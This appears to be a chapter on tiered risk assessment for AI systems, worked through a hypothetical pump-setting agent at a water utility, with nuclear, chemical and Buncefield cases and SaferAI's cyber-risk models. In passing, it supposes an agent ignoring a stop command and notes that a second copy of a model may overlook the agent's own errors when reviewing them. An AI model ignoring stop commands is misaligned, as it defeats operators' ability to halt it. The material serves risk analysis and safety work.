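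Past incidents are another source of scenarios. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. But many such databases depend on voluntary reports, which Ziosi and colleagues warn may reflect public attention more than likelihood or severity. A lack of reported incidents is therefore a poor reason to remove a scenario, though an incident is a good reason to add one. The utility's own logs may be more useful, because human operators have presumably set pumps wrongly too.

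### What the list leaves out

An assessor can recover from most mistakes at tier 1. A wrongly dismissed scenario stays on the list with the reason for its dismissal, so a reviewer may disagree with the reason, a trigger may reopen the entry, or somebody may pick it for a spot check. A scenario that nobody listed has no entry to review or reopen, so it never reaches a later tier.

Conservative assumptions don't make up for a missing scenario either, because doubling every estimate on the list adds nothing for a scenario that isn't on it. Drouin and colleagues accept that cautious estimates can deal only with omissions the analyst knows about. For unknown ones, they rely on other methods, such as safety margins. The utility could similarly make sure its staff can always run the pumps by hand, which would help whatever the agent had done wrong.

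Two teams can roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing by making their lists independently. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them appear in the next catch. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same scenarios, which is likely if they have the same employer and training. An outsider, or a pump operator who knows nothing about AI, may add more to the list than a second team of specialists.

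Time is probably better spent listing scenarios than refining tier 1 estimates. Studies done before the accidents at the Fukushima nuclear plant and the Oroville dam had underrated or overlooked the weaknesses that contributed to them.

### Groups and worst plausible cases

Estimating hundreds of scenarios one by one would take too long for a quick tier, so the assessor groups them and makes one estimate per group. Scenarios in a group should lead to the same kind of harm and face the same safeguards. The group's risk estimate has to be at least as high as the risk of its worst scenario.

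A scenario needs its own group if it bypasses a safeguard that applies to the others. Nuclear analysts take particular care with accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If they grouped such an accident with ordinary leaks, they would either understate the severity of the bypass or overstate that of the leaks. The utility can group settings that are too low, but a setting that bursts a main needs a separate group because changing the setting back doesn't undo the damage.

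The assessor then chooses a worst plausible case for the group. Drouin and colleagues use the term "worst credible outcome", meaning the worst one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. For example, an analyst estimating the fire risk in one room of a plant might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment in the room and that the sprinklers have no effect. Drouin and colleagues call an analysis "bounding" if both the outcome and its likelihood are at their worst credible values, and "conservative" if only one of them is.

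This definition depends heavily on the experts. Reactor engineers can draw on decades of operating records when they argue about what is credible. People who assess AI agents have much less evidence, and two of them may reasonably disagree about whether an agent would ever ignore a stop command. When the experts disagree, it seems safer to keep the worse case at tier 1.

Screening only the worst case can also miss a more serious risk. The largest flood that could strike a plant may be so rare that its risk falls below the screening level, while a smaller flood that comes once a century could damage the core. Drouin and colleagues therefore require analysts to check smaller, more frequent versions of a hazard before they dismiss the hazard entirely. Similarly, the agent might almost never stop all twelve pumps but fairly often leave one district without water.

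### The first estimate

Analysts can dismiss some scenarios without calculating anything. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Similarly, the utility can dismiss the scenario in which the agent puts too much chlorine in the water, provided the agent has no connection to the dosing equipment.

They attach two conditions that carry over well to AI. First, analysts should walk through the plant to confirm that it matches the drawings. Similarly, someone at the utility should test what the agent's account can actually reach. Second, analysts can't dismiss a hazard just because the plant meets its design rules, since its core damage frequency may still be above the cut-off. By the same reasoning, a certificate that an AI model passed its developer's safety standard is not enough to dismiss a scenario.

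Wrong pump settings need a number. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the agent's changes is wrong. At tier 1 the assessor assumes that every wrong change cuts off water to part of the town. The estimate gives no credit for safeguards, such as software that might reject a bad setting or an operator who might notice it in time:

10,000 changes × 0.001 wrong × 1 outage each = 10 outages a year

The utility has decided it can tolerate 0.02 outages a year from this cause, or one every 50 years. The estimate is 500 times higher, so the scenario goes on to the next tier.

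This gives the next tier a target, not a forecast, because many wrong settings would not affect anyone's water supply. If every wrong change could cause an outage, the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 500 of them.

The error rate deserves more scrutiny than the other inputs because it is the only one that could be too low. To be 95% confident that no more than 1 in 1,000 changes is wrong, the utility would need about 3,000 test changes with no errors, and the tests would have to resemble the real work.

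Someone also has to set the tolerable rate. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly set thresholds for model capabilities instead. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that determine how likely it is. An assessor of an AI system will therefore often have to ask the people responsible to choose a tolerable rate, and should do so before they see the estimate.

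If a cautious estimate fails the screen, the analyst may try a less cautious one. Drouin and colleagues describe a progression from bounding to conservative to realistic but limited analysis, and note that analysts generally reduce caution only as far as they need to get below the criterion. This saves work, but an analyst who keeps removing caution until the scenario passes is choosing assumptions to fit the result. Each reduction should rest on new evidence about the system, and every attempt should count against the hours allowed for the tier.

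### Multiplied caution

Most risk estimates multiply several inputs together. If the assessor picks a cautious value for each, the product is much more cautious than any of them.

An assessor who multiplies three inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, may mean to accept a 1 in 20 chance that the true value is higher than the result. If the inputs are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and the logarithms all have the same standard deviation, σ, the actual chance is about 1 in 450. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the logarithm of the product is 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above its middle. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, or about 1.732σ, because independent inputs are rarely all high at once. The result is therefore 4.935 / 1.732 = 2.85 standard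 deviations above the middle, or about the 99.8th percentile.

| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |

The same effect occurs when oil geologists estimate reserves. The AAPG Wiki, a reference work of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, warns that multiplying the 90% values for a field's area, thickness and recovery gives a 98.7% value for its reserves.

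Bogen's *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) shows that, in general, the extra caution depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain they are relative to each other, and the percentile chosen. If one of the three inputs has ten times the spread of the other two, the product is only at about the 97.5th percentile, because that input determines nearly all of the product's spread.

In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), Burmaster and Harris used this effect to criticise EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. They argued that the methods and inputs prescribed in EPA's guidance together required clean-ups to protect people far more than this policy did. A year earlier, *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment*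 (1992), a paper from the Massachusetts environmental regulator (MA DEP), had included "compounding conservativeness" in a list of common criticisms.

This is a good argument against using such numbers to decide how much soil to dig up, but a weaker one against using them to screen, where too much caution only leads to an unnecessary study. A more serious problem for screening is that scenarios get different amounts of caution. Suppose every cautious input is three times its median. A scenario with two such inputs is estimated at 9 times its median risk, and one with five at 243 times. The second looks 27 times worse even if the two are equally dangerous, so the assessor may study it first only because its calculation has more steps. Drouin and colleagues similarly warn that conservative estimates can hide the real sources of risk at a plant.

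The best argument for multiplying cautious inputs is that people are often overconfident. When there are few data, the "95th percentile" is a guess, and may be nearer the 70th. Three inputs at their 70th percentiles put the product at about the 82nd, which makes up for part of the error. However, multiplication magnifies optimism in the same way, so three inputs at their 40th percentiles put the product at the 33rd.

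Multiplying small probabilities can also produce absurdly low risk estimates. If a nuclear accident requires several human errors, one cause, such as an operator falling ill, could lead to more than one of them. Drouin and colleagues therefore suggest using a combined probability of at least 1 in 100,000, even if multiplying the individual probabilities gives a lower number. An analyst who wants to use a lower figure has to study in detail how the errors depend on each other.

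The assessor can reasonably decide how cautious the product should be and work back to the inputs. To put the product of three equally uncertain inputs at its 95th percentile, the assessor should set each at about its 83rd. This only works if the inputs have known distributions. For AI, the inputs are mostly guesses, and in those cases the extra caution is probably worth keeping. The assessor should then write down how many cautious inputs each estimate contains so that nobody reads the results as a ranking.

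### When small risks add up

Suppose an assessor dismisses every scenario with a frequency below one in a million a year. If 1,000 scenarios each fall just under that level, their combined frequency is about one in a thousand a year, which would be high enough to keep a single scenario in the assessment.

An assessor can even create the problem by dividing scenarios too finely. The pump agent's 10,000 changes cause 10 outages a year, so each change contributes 0.001 outages, a twentieth of the tolerable 0.02. If the assessor treated each change as a separate scenario, all 10,000 would pass.

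Drouin and colleagues deal with this by limiting the total as well as each item. Each accident sequence the analyst drops should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all of them together less than 5%. If the total is over 5%, the analyst has to lower the 1% limit until it isn't, so splitting a sequence into smaller ones doesn't get around the limits.

The rule has a practical difficulty, because the percentages refer to the final core damage frequency, which the analyst doesn't know until the detailed work is finished. The check has to use a provisional total at first and the real one later. A percentage also becomes more lenient as the plant becomes more dangerous. A fixed frequency has the opposite weakness, since a cut-off that is tiny for an old reactor may be a large part of the risk at a much safer new one. Some of the criteria that Drouin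 and colleagues give for dismissing the event that starts an accident combine the two, and they become stricter as fewer defences remain:

| The event happens less than once in | Other conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | Its frequency is under 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and core damage would also require at least two sets of safety equipment to fail independently |
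| 10 million years | Its frequency is under 1% of that core damage frequency, and it does not itself damage the core or open a way past the containment |
| 100 million years | None |

Nuclear analysts face the same problem inside their computer models. A model of a plant can generate an enormous number of combinations of failures that would damage the core, so the analysts set a cut-off and the computer ignores any combination less frequent than that. To find out whether the cut-off is low enough, they lower it and run the model again. They can stop when the total hardly changes. An invented plant might give these results:

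| Cut-off, per year | Core damage frequency, per year | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 6.0 in a million | |
| 1 in 100 million | 8.4 in a million | 40% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9.2 in a million | 10% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 9.4 in a million | 2% |

With the highest cut-off, the model would have missed more than a third of the risk, although no single missing combination happens more than once in 10 million years. The last step adds so little that lowering the cut-off further is probably pointless. The test only covers combinations that the model can generate, so it can't reveal a cause of failure that nobody included in the model.

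Anyone with a list of dismissed scenarios can run a simpler version by adding up the estimates for those scenarios. The sum will usually be too high, because each estimate is cautious, so a small sum is reassuring. If the sum is large, a few scenarios just under the screening level often account for most of it, and the assessor can send those to the next tier. This takes much less work than lowering the screening level for everything. If thousands of scenarios contribute about equally, they may share a cause, and the assessor should try combining them back into one scenario.

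## The middle and detailed tiers: from rough scores to one pathway in full

The tier 1 estimate for the pump agent was 10 outages a year, against a tolerable rate of 0.02, but it left out any safeguards that might catch a wrong setting. At the middle tier, the assessor accounts for them using rough figures that a few people can agree on in an afternoon. Scenarios that still look too risky go to the detailed tier, where analysts work out how a single pathway would unfold and how its safeguards might fail together.

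### Multiplying the safeguards

The chemical industry uses layer of protection analysis for the middle tier. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, discussions at a 1997 conference on process safety led to the book that set out the method in 2001. The analyst starts with how often the first event happens and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails when it is needed:

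frequency of harm = frequency of first event × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

The pump agent has two safeguards. An operator reviews its changes and misses 1 wrong setting in 10. After that, an automatic limit rejects any setting that would take the pressure outside a safe range, and it fails 1 time in 100.

10 wrong settings a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 outages a year

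That is one outage a century, or half the tolerable rate, so the assessor dismisses the scenario.

Analysts can use the same calculation to work out how reliable a safeguard has to be. With the operator as the only safeguard, the estimate is 10 × 0.1 = 1 outage a year. To bring that down to 0.02, they would need another safeguard that fails at most 1 time in 50. Chemical companies often run the analysis to decide how reliable a new shutdown system should be before they buy it.

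If several first events lead to the same harm, the analyst repeats the multiplication for each and adds the results. The analyst may also multiply by the chance of other conditions the harm requires, such as a spark igniting leaked petrol or somebody standing nearby. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, calls the method semi-quantified because it gives only an order of magnitude, with frequencies and failure chances in powers of ten.

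All of this relies on counting a safeguard only if it can stop the scenario by itself and doesn't depend on another safeguard or on whatever caused the first event. If two safeguards need the same part to work, the analyst should count them as one.

### Petrol tanks

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. One gauge displayed the level in the control room and was meant to trigger three alarms at successively higher levels. A separate switch, set higher still, was meant to shut off the fuel automatically. Anyone who treated the three alarms as independent safeguards, each failing 1 time in 10, would have calculated that all three would fail together only 1 time in 1,000.

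The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, reports that the gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning, and none of the three alarms could sound because all relied on it. The separate switch didn't work either. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the company that installed it left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after six, injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

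The stuck gauge is a common cause, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Although the switch was designed to be independent of the gauge and failed for a different technical reason, the regulators traced both failures to poor maintenance and management. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with it properly. An analyst who looks only for shared parts can overlook that safeguards depend on the same contractor.

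After the explosion, an industry and government task group recommended layer of protection analysis for fuel depots. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, then examined 15 of the studies that operators had sent to the regulator. The inputs varied enormously:

| | Lowest of the 15 | Highest of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First events a year, all kinds | 0.0002 | 12 |
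| Chance that every safeguard fails | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Chance that an overflow then kills someone | 0.0004 | 0.07 |

Some of this variation is real, because the depots handled different fuels and received them in different ways. But the studies' figures for one first event, overcharging a tank, ranged from nine times a year to once in 300 million years. Chambers and colleagues point out that analysts can get unrealistically low frequencies by splitting a first event into components and assuming they are independent.

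Many of the studies failed to show that their safeguards were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller seemed to be part of more than one safeguard. One study counted the gauge both as an initiating event and as a safeguard. Others used low staffing to justify a small chance that anyone would be near the tank, then used it again to justify a small chance of death. Only one of the 15 studies tested how changing an input would affect its result, and it changed only one input.

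Even so, 11 of the 15 recommended a new or better system to prevent overfilling, which Chambers and colleagues thought was a good position given the state of the analyses. So a poor analysis can still lead to a sensible decision, at least when the remedy is well known and the analyst is inclined to buy it. I would not count on this for AI, where fewer remedies are well known.

The studies also had to follow a rule in the industry's safety standard, BS EN 61511, that would have helped the water utility. Under this rule, an analyst can't claim a failure chance below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm or control system, whatever a more detailed calculation suggests. An analyst can claim a lower chance only for systems built and maintained to a safety rating. If the pump's pressure limit has no such rating, the estimate becomes 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 outages a year, which is five times the tolerable rate,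 so the scenario goes on to the detailed tier.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. A group discusses each scenario, picks a row and a column, and reads off the rating.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) proved that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. This can happen even in a grid with four cells. Suppose the utility divides likelihood at a 50% chance a year and severity at 5,000 homes. It rates a risk high if both values are above these thresholds, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

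| | Chance a year | Homes cut off | Rating | Average homes cut off a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck valve | 60% | 1,000 | Medium | 600 |
| Pump failure | 40% | 4,000 | Low | 1,600 |

The pump failure is more than twice as large a risk but gets the lower rating. Risks of equal size lie along a curve, because a higher likelihood makes up for a lower severity. Cells have straight edges, so the curve generally passes through cells with different ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard puts two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

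Matrices do worst when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, which is common. Suppose that for every risk on the utility's list, the chance of it happening and the share of the town's homes affected add up to 75%. Every risk rated medium is then smaller than every risk rated low, so the utility would do better to choose priorities at random than to follow the ratings. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this. He also finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

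Mistakes are more limited when each band of a matrix covers a factor of ten. The assessor numbers the bands on each side and adds the two numbers to get a score. Each cell contains risks that differ by up to a factor of 100, and a risk can be almost ten times larger than one that scores a point higher. But risks whose scores differ by two or more are always in the right order, so an assessor can use the matrix safely by treating neighbouring scores as ties.

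The cell for "extremely unlikely but catastrophic" risks is harder to fix. If the lowest likelihood band goes down to zero, this cell includes risks that are close to zero. An organisation that gives the cell the top rating will rank some trivial risks above substantial ones. If it gives the cell a lower rating, no catastrophe that people consider extremely unlikely can get the top rating. A lower limit on the band solves the problem in theory, but then somebody has to say whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, and people often use a matrix to avoid making that estimate.

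Defenders of matrices say they help a workshop reach a result quickly, get people talking, and make different teams' ratings more consistent. They also object that critics study the grid without the evidence and discussion behind the ratings. These are fair points, and when the likelihoods are guesses, errors in those guesses may well matter more than the shape of the cells. But Cox notes that little research has rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and people can have a good discussion without producing a faulty ranking. PRA for AI uses a table of this general kind, with bands that span orders of magnitude.

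A matrix is good enough for deciding which scenarios to discuss first, but layer of protection analysis is better for dismissing a scenario, because a reviewer can see and dispute each number.

### One pathway in full

Analysts at the water utility now study the wrong settings in detail. They find that 5% come from a pressure sensor that sometimes gives false readings. The operator's screen and the automatic limit both use that sensor. When its reading is wrong, the operator sees normal pressure and the limit does not reject the setting, so both safeguards fail.

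An event tree starts from the first event and works forwards, splitting into branches wherever something could go one way or another. This one first splits by the cause of the wrong setting, then by whether each safeguard works. Only the branches where both safeguards fail end in an outage:

| Cause of the wrong setting | Wrong settings a year | Operator misses it | Limit fails | Outages a year |
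|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor reading | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Anything else | 9.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.0095 |
| Total | 10 | | | 0.51 |

The town can expect an outage about every two years instead of once a century. Assessors who stopped at the middle tier would have dismissed a risk 25 times the tolerable limit. The sensor accounts for 98% of that risk.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm. The analyst writes "part of the town has no water" at the top, asks what could cause it, and repeats the question for each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. The outage happens if either the sensor gives a false reading that leads to a wrong setting, OR the agent makes some other error AND the operator misses it AND the limit fails. Analysts then look for the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the harm.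 Here, one set contains three failures and the other contains only the sensor fault. Because that fault can cause the outage by itself, analysts can identify it as a warning sign before anyone has estimated a probability.

Correcting the middle tier's failure rates is not enough to fix its estimate. The limit's 1 in 100 presumably came from tests with a working sensor. With sensor faults included, the limit fails for 5.95% of wrong settings and the operator misses 14.5%. Multiplying the corrected rates gives 10 × 0.145 × 0.0595 = 0.086 outages a year, only about a sixth of the right answer.

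The multiplication needs a conditional probability, which is the chance that one thing happens given that another already has. For any two failures *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

If the operator has missed a wrong setting, the chance that the limit also fails is 35%, because a missed error is quite likely to be a sensor error. Then 10 × 0.145 × 0.35 gives 0.51 again. Experts estimating a safeguard's reliability should therefore assume that the earlier safeguards have failed, and think about what could have made them fail.

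The analysts can also calculate how much sharing the middle tier could have tolerated. The total stays within 0.02 only if the sensor causes no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the errors. An assessor at the middle tier could have asked whether the two safeguards had anything in common that might cause that share of the errors. Listing what each safeguard needs to work, such as power, data, software and particular people, takes perhaps an hour and requires no probabilities. For AI systems, the list should include the model itself. If a second copy of the agent's model reviews the agent's changes, it may well overlook the agent's errors.

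### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing how much the result moves. For the pump agent:

| Change | Outages a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 0.25 |
| The operator misses 1 wrong setting in 100 | 0.50 |
| The limit fails 1 time in 1,000 | 0.50 |
| The sensor causes 1% of errors | 0.11 |
| The limit gets its own sensor | 0.0145 |

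Making either safeguard ten times better barely reduces the risk, and halving the agent's errors still leaves it far above the limit. Adding a second sensor brings the risk within the limit and probably costs less than the other changes. The tree also keeps one cautious assumption from tier 1, that every uncaught error cuts off somebody's water. Relaxing that assumption would bring the risk below 0.02 only if the analysts could show that at most 1 in 25 uncaught errors cuts off anyone's water.

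The 5% is an estimate. Suppose it comes from trials in which the agent made 60 wrong changes and the sensor caused 3 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the sensor's share is then about 1% to 14%, which puts the risk between 0.11 and 1.4 outages a year. Even the low end is more than five times the limit, so the utility can buy the sensor without running more trials.

When several inputs are uncertain, analysts give each one a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo calculation. The random draws must also reflect the dependencies. If the calculation draws the operator's failures and the limit's failures separately, it will repeat the middle tier's mistake in every draw and produce a range that looks precise but is centered on the wrong answer.

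### Asking experts

Often there are no trials to count, so analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgement into numbers. In the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates and reasons independently, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers.

It is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite three to four months as typical for a three-round study. A 1990 risk assessment of five US nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. This is one reason few scenarios can go through the detailed tier.

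A newer version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts discuss their first estimates before they give final ones. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking them for a fixed range such as 90%, is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

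The analyst then turns the answers into a distribution. For quantities such as a number of attackers, a common choice is the PERT distribution, whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If an expert's best guess is 100, with limits of 50 and 450, the mean of the estimate is 150. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the best guess, so analysts who multiplied everyone's best guesses would usually understate the risk.

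### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has used these methods to model how much damage criminals and states could do through AI-assisted cyberattacks. It aimed to estimate the harm in dollars a year, a figure that developers' capability thresholds do not provide.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. The companion report on the results, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates, and cases where they expected AI to make little difference. This is a sensible way to choose nine models, but it is biased towards familiar attacks, as Murray, Barrett and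 colleagues admit. It could miss attacks that become possible only with AI, because they have no history.

For each scenario, the expected damage is a product of four factors:

damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team split the attack's chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives. They included a step only if failing at it would stop the attack, and they estimated each step's probability assuming the previous step had succeeded. They split some steps further with AND and OR gates, as in a fault tree. A third gate, CHOICE, covers cases where the attacker can try only one of several methods.

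Modellers must judge how finely to split a pathway. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step holds attackers back. But every split forces the modeller to name particular routes, and attackers may use others. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate different steps, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. The team stopped splitting when choosing among the routes seemed likely to introduce more error than making a single overall estimate.

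They first used incident data and published statistics to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, and had an expert review each model. To check this process, they secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test covered only one reviewer and one model.

Next they needed to know how AI changes each factor. Hardly any data exist on this, so they used scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the factor for attackers with full access to an AI that could solve that task but none harder. A pilot,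 *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried the idea on a single probability.

One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, needed 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. That panel took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

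Finally, they combined everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. If one cause affects several steps, the modeller can draw it as a shared parent with an arrow to each. In the utility's case, the sensor would be a parent of both safeguards. In each run, the Monte Carlo calculation draws all its inputs from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout. Mixing experts within a run would partly cancel their differences and make the results look more certain than they are.

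### The results and their spread

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI. An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it further. The main cause varied by scenario. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues say this is because the simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and because they often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates had. The second reason is statistical, since changing the range can lower the mean even when the best guess stays the same. If the expert in the PERT example narrowed the range to between 80 and 120,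 the mean would fall from 150 to 100, and the estimated risk would drop by a third.

For ransomware attacks against small companies, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The difference in the total is so large partly because the estimates are multiplied together. If one group's estimates were 70% lower for attackers, attempts and damage, its total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the other group's.

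The humans also disagreed with one another, more about quantities than about probabilities. A few very high estimates pulled the mean risk above the middle half of the results. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently overlooking that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The team's state of the art also dates from late 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

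Lorenz and Fritz asked five simulated experts to predict how well AI agents would score on security benchmarks, given the scores of other agents. With the two strongest models they tested, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But predicting benchmark scores is much easier than predicting crime, and nobody can check predictions about crime in the same way. When Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware study, they found a consistent gap between human and simulated experts on one item and traced it to an ambiguous question. After they clarified the question, the estimates were consistent. In human panels too, some apparent disagreement about risk may come from people interpreting the same question differently.

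Dependence between inputs remains a weak point. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current AI risk models assume independent inputs, and that this is rarely justified. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be dependent, and one with 10 inputs has 45. SaferAI's questions deal with part of the problem, because each step assumes success at the one before. But they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Leaving out that link would make the risk estimate too low, while the models' assumption that defences stay constant as AI improves would make it too high.

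SaferAI also has not tested the models against real losses. That test may become harder. Jackson and colleagues warn that as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will no longer be able to tell what attacks without AI would have looked like.

### Asking for the outcome directly

One AI safety researcher questioned the whole approach when SaferAI presented it online. He suspected that security experts would give better answers if SaferAI described the AI to them and asked how much damage to expect in a year. The experts could then consider that profitable attacks attract imitators, that defenders spend more as losses grow, and that governments may step in. A fixed formula leaves these factors out, and any one of them could change the total more than all the careful work on individual steps. He added that experts who agree on the narrow questions but not on the total must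 disagree about the model, and that this disagreement is not visible in the formula.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited three older studies in which breaking a question down had improved people's estimates. With a broad question, each expert may silently imagine a different scenario. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so defenders can't use it to decide which step to work on. But SaferAI conceded that multiplying the answers might cancel any accuracy gained from the narrow questions. It would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to check the detailed model, but hasn't yet had the time or money.

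I think the critic is probably right about the total and SaferAI about the parts. The pump agent shows why both approaches are useful. If asked how often they expected the agent to cause an outage, operators who remembered the sensor malfunctioning might have said every few years. The gap between that and the multiplied estimate of once a century would have been a good reason to look for something the multiplication had missed. But the utility could not have learned from the operators' answer alone that a second sensor would fix the problem, or that more careful reviews would hardly help. Adding the broad question to a panel that is already meeting takes very little effort, and a large gap between the two answers is a good reason to reopen the model.

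## Recording scenarios and reasons so that others can check them

Others can check the water utility's middle-tier estimate of 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 outages a year because the assessor wrote down each safeguard and its failure rate. A reviewer who knows the equipment could point out that both safeguards use the same sensor. If the assessor had written only "low risk", the reviewer would have had to redo the analysis to find the mistake.

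US nuclear plants have a useful standard for how much to write. Owners may make some changes to a plant without asking NRC first. They usually screen each change, and if it might harm a function described in the plant's safety report, they evaluate it in full against eight criteria. The industry's trade association, NEI, asks for explanations complete enough that another knowledgeable reviewer could draw the same conclusion (NEI 2000). Stating only the conclusion, or restating the criterion in the negative, is not enough. Evaluators should write more when a change is more complex or matters more for safety. NEI considers written reasons particularly important where engineers have no agreed method, as with the reliability of software, and most of AI risk assessment also lacks an agreed method.

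### What each tier needs

A tier 1 dismissal needs only a few lines stating the scenario, the reason for dropping it, the evidence, and what would reopen it. If the assessor calculated anything, the entry should also list the inputs and mark the conservative ones.

At the middle tier, the assessor adds the failure rate of each safeguard, where the figure came from, and what the safeguard needs to work. This takes about a page. A reviewer can then check whether two safeguards depend on the same thing.

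A detailed analysis needs a record that lets another analyst repeat the calculation and get the same answer. The record needs to include the event tree or fault tree, the data, the exact version of the AI system, and how much the result changes with each input. If the analysts consulted experts, they should keep each expert's answers and reasons, since an average hides disagreements and misunderstandings.

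### PRA for AI's entry log

The spreadsheet that comes with PRA for AI includes a form called the Risk Assessment Entry Log, which is a good model for the fuller records. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, list what assessors must write down for each pathway. For the pump agent's faulty sensor, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
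|---|---|
| Steps of the pathway | The sensor gives a false reading; the agent chooses a wrong setting; the operator and the automatic limit see normal pressure; part of the town loses water |
| Assumptions, with reasons | Every uncaught error cuts off somebody's water. Kept from tier 1 because nobody has tested it |
| Evidence and its quality | Trials with 60 wrong changes, 3 of them caused by the sensor. Relevant, but few |
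| Uncertainties and possible biases | The sensor's true share of errors could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The trials took place in summer |
| Severity | One district without water for some hours |
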